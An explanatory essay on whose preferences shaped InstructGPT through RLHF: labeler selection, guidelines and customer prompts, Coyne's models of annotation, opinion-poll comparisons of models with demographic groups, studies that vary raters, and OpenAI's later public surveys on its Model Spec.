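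The researchers influenced the data by picking labelers who tended to agree with them, writing the instructions and answering questions about hard cases. The instructions contain many small moral decisions. For example, in the evaluation guide, a sentence explaining how people usually make homemade bombs counts as highly harmful, and one defending Stalin's treatment of his enemies counts as potentially harmful. Both examples appear in González Barman, Lohse and de Regt's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: Whose Culture, Whose Values, Whose Perspectives?*, a philosophical critique of the method.

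Labelers also judged whether an output denigrated a "protected class," using a list from OpenAI. The list includes veteran status, citizenship and genetic information, all familiar from American anti-discrimination law, but omits caste and social class. A Bangladeshi or Indian labeler who followed it was therefore applying a largely American idea of which groups need protection.

Customers supplied prompts but never marked which output they preferred. (In a survey of AI companies' labeling practices, Chalkidis wonders how OpenAI collected comparisons from customers without training them. It didn't, because labelers ranked the outputs for customers' prompts too.) The prompts still matter, because reinforcement learning maximizes an average over them. If a share *w*ᵢ of the prompts belongs to use case *i*, and the model's average score on that use case is *R*ᵢ, the part of the objective that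 depends on the reward model is

$$\sum_i w_i R_i$$

Generation made up 45.6% of customers' prompts in the reward model's dataset, and extraction made up 1.9%. If reinforcement learning used the same mix, an improvement in generation would count 24 times as much as an equal improvement in extraction.

Some customers were building products for other people, whose interests could differ from their own. Ouyang and colleagues give the example of a customer who wants a model that keeps people on a platform as long as possible, which those people may not want. Labelers couldn't see where an output would appear, so they would have struggled to notice such a conflict.

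OpenAI's customers did not represent everyone who used language models, let alone everyone affected by them. For most of the project, OpenAI admitted customers from a waitlist that had started with its own employees, which the researchers acknowledge biased the group toward "our own networks". The bias affected which tasks the model was trained on, since customers didn't judge the answers. People close to an AI company were probably more likely than most to test a chatbot for a startup, and less likely to want help with a benefits form. The effect may have faded as the list grew, but the paper does not break customers down by when or how they joined.

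### Models for different groups

Ouyang and colleagues say they are not claiming that the researchers, the labelers or the customers are the right source of preferences. They also doubt that involving more people would settle the matter, because no single model can match everyone's preferences, and some people would reject any compromise.

"Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback" suggests training models that can be conditioned on the preferences of particular groups, so that people with different values could use different models. One way to do this would be to give the reward model a third input, *g*, for the group whose preferences it should predict. Its score for a response *y* to a prompt *x* would then change from *r*(*x*, *y*) to *r*(*x*, *y*, *g*).

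Suppose 70% of labelers prefer output A to output B 90% of the time, and the other 30% prefer A only 20% of the time. Together, they prefer A 69% of the time, so an ordinary reward model scores A about 0.80 points higher for everyone. A model conditioned on the labeler's group would score A 2.20 points higher for the larger group and B 1.39 points higher for the smaller one.

OpenAI would have needed to know which group each labeler belonged to, but its demographic survey was anonymous. The researchers also raise two objections to their own proposal. The first is that a model that suits its users can still affect other people, as when an employer uses one to assess job applicants. The second is that someone has to decide which groups to represent and how people can opt out, which would be hard to do fairly because everyone belongs to several groups at once.

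### What were the labelers supposed to be doing?

Why OpenAI should have followed the labelers' preferences is a separate question from how those preferences entered the data. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three possible reasons. A labeler might rank an output low because it contains a joke about Islam.

The labeler acts as an extension of the designers, who don't have time to judge every output themselves. A ranking is correct if the designers would have given it, and they can overrule it if they disagree. It therefore makes sense to hire labelers who share the designers' judgment and to test them against answers the designers wrote.

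When a ranking serves as evidence, the designers may learn something from it, so they have a reason to reconsider if they disagree. It might be evidence about a fact, such as whether a dose of medicine is safe, or about a community's views, such as whether Muslims would find a joke offensive. A company should use experts for questions of fact, and a representative sample or people who know the community well for questions about its views. It should also record disagreement, because it needs to know how divided the community is.

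If annotators have authority, their ranking counts because of who made it, as a jury's verdict does. Coyne argues that annotators could have this authority if they were a random or representative sample of the population and the designers agreed to be bound by their decisions. The designers would then have no reason to expect high agreement, and removing dissenters would defeat the purpose.

Coyne classifies InstructGPT as extension. He cites the researchers' statement "we are aligning to our preferences", the 75% agreement cutoffs in the screening test, and the scores that researchers gave candidates' demonstrations. The statement is only one of the paper's four points, but the screening test strongly supports Coyne's reading. So does OpenAI's decision to have one person label most comparisons, since a second opinion mainly helps to catch mistakes if every labeler is standing in for the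 same few researchers. The authority model doesn't fit, because the labelers weren't a representative sample and OpenAI never agreed to be bound by them.

Some parts of the campaign fit the extension model less well. OpenAI asked candidates which groups' sensitive speech they could identify, which makes sense only if they might know things the researchers didn't. Coyne makes the same argument about the test in which candidates flagged sensitive text, but it is less convincing there because OpenAI scored candidates against the researchers' own flags.

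The guidelines also leave the labeler's role unclear. They tell labelers to ensure that outputs are "helpful, truthful, and harmless", but Coyne points out that a labeler could judge this by company policy, personal conviction or community standards. He suggests that such vague instructions may partly explain why annotators often disagree. InstructGPT's labelers could at least ask the researchers, whose answers would have steered them back toward the researchers' own judgments.

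Two other features of the campaign look more like gathering evidence. Labelers had to work out what a customer meant, which is a fact about the customer. OpenAI also checked whether unscreened labelers liked the model, which would hardly have mattered if it had only wanted to copy the researchers' judgment.

Coyne allows for a mixed model, which probably fits best. In this model, designers may want annotators to extend the designers' own judgment about something external. InstructGPT's researchers wanted a model that did what users intended, so labelers were extending the researchers' judgment about what users wanted. If this model fits, the screening test should have measured how well candidates guessed what customers meant by their prompts, which OpenAI could have learned by asking some of them. Instead, OpenAI compared candidates' guesses with the researchers' guesses.

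The distinction also affects who is responsible for a bad output. A company might present its annotators as independent experts or representatives of the public while selecting them for agreement with its staff. Coyne warns that this could amount to "responsibility laundering", because the company would seem to share responsibility with people who had little real say. Ouyang and colleagues largely avoid this by stating that their own preferences shaped the model. OpenAI has since become less open, and Chalkidis found nothing new in its reports on GPT-4 and later models about how it chooses annotators.

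Coyne recommends collecting different kinds of judgment in different ways. A company could set its model's tone itself, ask experts about medical accuracy, survey a community about what offends it, and let a representative group decide whether the model should take sides in a political dispute. InstructGPT's labelers had to combine all these considerations in one ranking. Separate collection would cost more, and Coyne acknowledges that somebody would still have to decide how much each kind of judgment should count.

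### The argument over representation

González Barman and his co-authors argue that a more varied group of evaluators would make models more accurate as well as fairer. They reason that people's social positions affect what they notice, so similar people tend to share blind spots. In primatology, for example, researchers long emphasized the role of males in shaping social hierarchies and overlooked the active role of females. The bias became apparent only when more women entered the field.

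They say the InstructGPT labelers lacked diversity and that almost half were American and a third Filipino. The survey table they reprint gives 17% American and 22% Filipino. The mistake matters because OpenAI had a fairly international team applying rules written by researchers at an American company, which is a different problem from having a largely American team. The respondents varied much less in age and education than in nationality.

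The critique of the guidelines is stronger. González Barman and his co-authors want a panel with varied backgrounds and values to write the instructions and settle disputes about them, with the Universal Declaration of Human Rights as a starting point for moral limits. Such a panel could have changed the list of protected classes and the order of priorities, which hiring different labelers would not have done.

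The InstructGPT researchers answer such criticism by saying that they set out only to show that their technique can align a model with a specific reference group for a specific application. This is a good defense of the experiment but a weaker one of OpenAI's next step, making models trained on the same human data the default for its customers. The choice of reference group then affected many people outside it.

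It is also unclear how often a more representative group of labelers would have made a difference. Labelers in Manila and Ohio would presumably agree that a shopping list with missing ingredients is worse than a complete one, and labelers marked few prompts as sensitive. But people may differ in the length, tone and degree of confidence they prefer in any answer, and the reward model learned those preferences from ordinary prompts as well as sensitive ones.

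Representation is also hard to define. González Barman and his co-authors doubt that a panel could truly represent the world's population, and they don't think sexist or racist values should guide the instructions. They ask which differences between people matter most, and whether companies should deliberately overrepresent marginalized groups. They suggest trying slightly different mixes of evaluators to see how the models change. This is sensible because representation matters much less if changing the labelers barely changes the model.

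### Comparing models with opinion polls

In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (2023), Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues used an early and influential method to measure whose views models express. They took 1,498 multiple-choice questions from Pew Research Center polls of Americans, on topics from guns to personal relationships, and put them to nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs. They recorded the probability each model gave to each answer and compared these probabilities with the answers of 60 demographic groups.

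For a question with *N* ordered answers, such as "a great deal" to "not at all", they scored the match between the model's distribution of answers *D*₁ and a group's distribution *D*₂ as

$$1-\frac{W(D_1,D_2)}{N-1}$$

*W* is the Wasserstein distance, the smallest total movement needed to turn one distribution into the other. Moving all the probability from the first answer to the second gives a distance of 1, and moving it to the fourth gives 3. The researchers averaged the scores over all questions, and an average score of 1 means a perfect match.

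These are some of the results for GPT-3 ("davinci") and three of its instruction-trained successors:

| Group of Americans | davinci | text-davinci-001 | text-davinci-002 | text-davinci-003 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Very conservative | 0.772 | 0.697 | 0.734 | 0.661 |
| Moderate | 0.792 | 0.716 | 0.763 | 0.705 |
| Liberal | 0.774 | 0.715 | 0.767 | 0.721 |
| Very liberal | 0.768 | 0.708 | 0.761 | 0.711 |
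| Income under $30,000 | 0.801 | 0.716 | 0.758 | 0.692 |
| Income of $100,000 or more | 0.777 | 0.710 | 0.764 | 0.708 |

GPT-3 matched the opinions of liberals and very conservative people almost equally well. Text-davinci-003's match score was 0.060 higher for liberals. GPT-3 also matched the lowest income group better than the highest, while the reverse was true of text-davinci-003. Santurkar and colleagues conclude that training on human feedback shifted the models toward the opinions of liberal, wealthy and educated people.

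The shift is only relative, because text-davinci-003 matched every group in the table less closely than GPT-3 did. The match with liberals fell from 0.774 to 0.721, and the matches with the lowest earners and very conservative people fell the most.

Overconfidence explains much of this. On most questions, text-davinci-003 gave one answer a probability above 99%, whereas real groups are divided. If a group splits 50%, 30%, 15% and 5% over four answers, a model that always picks the group's favorite scores 0.75, the same as a model that expresses no opinion and gives each answer a probability of 25%. Santurkar and colleagues accounted for this by also comparing the models with exaggerated versions of each group's opinions, which favor the group's most common views. On contentious topics, text-davinci-003 came close to the exaggerated versions for liberals and moderates.

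Reinforcement learning can greatly amplify a slight preference, as it may have done with hedging, so the model's 99% certainty is weak evidence of how strongly labelers felt.

### Did the models resemble the labelers?

Santurkar and colleagues note that the groups the OpenAI models matched best "line up with" the labelers in the InstructGPT survey, who were mostly young and educated. All the models matched people aged 65 and over poorly, and none of the labelers who answered the survey was that old.

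The evidence for this resemblance is limited. OpenAI's survey didn't ask about politics, income or religion, so it isn't known whether the labelers were liberal, wealthy or secular. Only three of the 18 respondents who gave their nationality were American, yet the polls covered only people in the United States. A Filipino graduate may have little in common politically with an American one. Santurkar and colleagues warn in a footnote that they can't conclude their method recovers the labelers' views, because OpenAI's production data and workforce were not public.

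Results for other models also show that training on human preferences doesn't always favor the same people. Yang (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, put poll questions to seven openly available reward models and treated their scores for each answer as opinions. These opinions best matched those of people from the American South with less formal education, whereas Santurkar and colleagues had found that OpenAI's models leaned toward the well educated. The seven models ranked demographic groups fairly consistently, with an average correlation of 0.67.

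Overall agreement with people varied more by model than by group. On a second dataset, the match with all respondents ranged from 0.732 to 0.930 across models. Part of that range may come from how widely each model spreads its scores, since Yang converts scores to probabilities with a formula that treats larger gaps between them as more certain opinions.

*The Ghost Annotator* (2026) compares models with human annotators in content moderation. In most of its tests, the models agreed least with men aged 18 to 30 from Sub-Saharan Africa and most with women aged 30 to 50 from Oceania. This would be a little surprising if models simply absorbed the views of the people who labeled their data, since AI companies have hired many annotators in Kenya. But this result is weak evidence either way, because companies rarely say who labeled a particular model's data.

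### Separating the labelers from everything else

A model's opinions could come from its original training text, the prompts, the guidelines, the labelers or the training method. Comparing GPT-3 with an instruction-trained model can't separate these influences, because OpenAI introduced the last four together. OpenAI's later models may also have started from different pretrained models.

Researchers can learn more by training models themselves and changing one thing at a time. In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) varied the raters. They recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate answers from a single pool, all on gender-related topics. The raters scored each answer from 1 to 5 on toxicity, emotional awareness and three other qualities. The researchers then trained separate models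 on equal numbers of ratings from different groups.

Ratings from different groups produced different models. On emotional awareness, training on liberals' ratings instead of conservatives' improved results by 5.0 percentage points, and training on White participants' ratings instead of Black participants' improved them by 4.7 points. On toxicity, training on women's ratings instead of men's improved results by 3.4 points.

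This is the most direct evidence that who labels the data can change a model, but it has limits. Each participant rated only five answers and each answer had about three raters, so different groups mostly rated different answers, and some of the gap could be luck. The topics were also likely to divide men and women, or liberals and conservatives, so the effect would probably be smaller on typical customer prompts.

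People within the same group also often disagreed about toxicity. Their agreement was only 0.33 to 0.44 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The way the researchers combined the ratings mattered too, since keeping all the conflicting ratings reduced toxicity about 53% more than using the majority's rating. OpenAI's choices about ties and repeated labels may therefore have affected InstructGPT as much as the labelers' backgrounds did.

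*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) compared reward models trained from different base models, controlling for the source and amount of preference data. The reward models still differed in their values, and the differences resembled those between the base models. InstructGPT's reward model also started from a version of GPT-3, so its scores probably reflected some preferences that no labeler had expressed.

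*What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (2025) reports that the original training text of the open models it covers contains 1.7 to 2.7 times as much politically aligned content as their later training data. This doesn't prove the original text has more influence, because later training can have a large effect with little data. But a left-leaning answer from a model is poor evidence that its labelers leaned left.

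The labelers' two main tasks may also have differed in influence. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) asked Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models 550 questions about contested topics at many points during training, and used GPT-4o to classify each answer as supporting, neutral or opposed. Supervised fine-tuning changed the models' positions early and sometimes greatly. Training on real conversations between users and GPT-3.5 raised one Llama model's share of neutral answers about immigration by 38 percentage points. Training the same model on a dataset of machine-written instructions raised the neutral share by 1 point and the supporting share by 15.

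Preference training usually changed the models' positions less. With PPO, the algorithm OpenAI used for InstructGPT, support rose by 5 points on abortion, 11 on immigration and 20 on climate change. Bhatia and colleagues found that the changes were often small because the preferred and rejected answers in the standard dataset they used usually expressed nearly the same values, which gave the model little to learn about values. When they built a dataset in which the two answers clearly differed in values, preference training changed the models' positions much more.

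Likewise, an InstructGPT labeler who favored more immigration could express that in a ranking only if the outputs took different positions on immigration. Labelers had more freedom when they wrote demonstrations, but few of the prompts for those were sensitive. This suggests that the labelers' political opinions had few opportunities to influence the model, while their taste in length and tone could affect almost every ranking.

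OpenAI could have measured the labelers' influence by having two groups from different backgrounds rank the same outputs under the same guidelines, then training a reward model on each group's rankings. Repeating this with a second set of guidelines would have shown whether the guidelines or the labelers mattered more. OpenAI's tests on held-out labelers came closest to this, but it did not choose those labelers for their different backgrounds.

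### Asking the public about OpenAI's rules

OpenAI has since asked a larger group of people how its models should behave. It said in February 2025 that it had been running pilot studies with around 1,000 people, and in August its *Collective alignment* (2025) reported the results of a survey of about that size. Sandhini Agarwal, one of the InstructGPT researchers, was a core contributor.

The participants lived in 19 countries, and about a third lived in the United States. They saw prompts on which people might reasonably disagree about the best response, each with four candidates. OpenAI generated three of the candidates to cover a range of realistic opinions and the fourth with GPT-4o. Participants ranked the four responses, explained their choices and scored criteria for a good answer. Each person reviewed between 5 and 20 prompts, for a total of between 5,000 and 20,000 rankings. By comparison,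 about 40 labelers ranked outputs for some 33,000 prompts to train InstructGPT's reward model.

OpenAI then had GPT-5 Thinking rank the same responses according to the company's Model Spec, its published rules for model behavior. On average, participants agreed with these rankings about 80% of the time. Disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

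The average could hide a dissatisfied minority. Agreement would be 80% whether everyone disagreed with the rules on a fifth of the choices or a fifth of the participants disagreed on every choice. OpenAI says that disagreements between participants are important and leaves them for future research. It also warns that its ranking model had already been trained on human preference data, which probably influenced how it interpreted the rules. Some of the 80% agreement may therefore reflect that earlier training.

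OpenAI tried both an automated process and one led by a researcher to turn disagreements into proposed rule changes. The researcher inferred from one conversation that participants would want the model to recognize an indirect sign of suicidal intent, which the automated process missed. OpenAI then reviewed the proposals internally, adopting some, postponing others and rejecting the rest. It did not check with the participants that the proposals matched what they had meant.

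In Coyne's terms, the participants supplied evidence about public opinion but had no authority, because OpenAI kept the final decision. OpenAI also chose the prompts and required participants to read English. Participants judged example responses rather than the rules themselves, but OpenAI used their rankings and explanations to look for rules to change. Ouyang and colleagues don't describe using labelers' rankings this way. OpenAI also published the participants' responses, so outsiders can look for disagreements that don't show in the average, but it has never released the InstructGPT rankings.

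A follow-up on OpenAI's alignment blog uses the criteria that participants scored. A positive score means a response should do what the criterion describes, a negative score means it should avoid doing so, and the size of the score, up to 10, shows how much the participant cares. InstructGPT's rankings didn't record how much labelers cared. Participants could also write their own criteria, but nobody else rated those, so their scores don't show whether other people shared the concern.

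Ryan Lowe, one of the two leaders of the InstructGPT team, later worked on a different way to find out what people value. In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024), Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman describe using a chatbot to interview people about what should guide a model's response in a particular situation. Participants then judge which of two values is wiser for that situation, and their judgments link the values into a "moral graph". The values that people consider wisest rank highest, even if few participants started out with them.

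The team tried this with a representative sample of 500 Americans and three deliberately divisive questions, including one about abortion. Afterward, 89.1% of participants felt well represented by the process, and 89% thought the final graph was fair even if their own value wasn't voted the wisest. On the abortion question, the values of women who had sought advice about abortion often ranked at the top, although nobody had designated these women as experts. These results are encouraging for such a divisive subject, but they measure what people thought of the process. The team did not train a model on the graph, so the study doesn't show whether participants would have liked such a model's answers.
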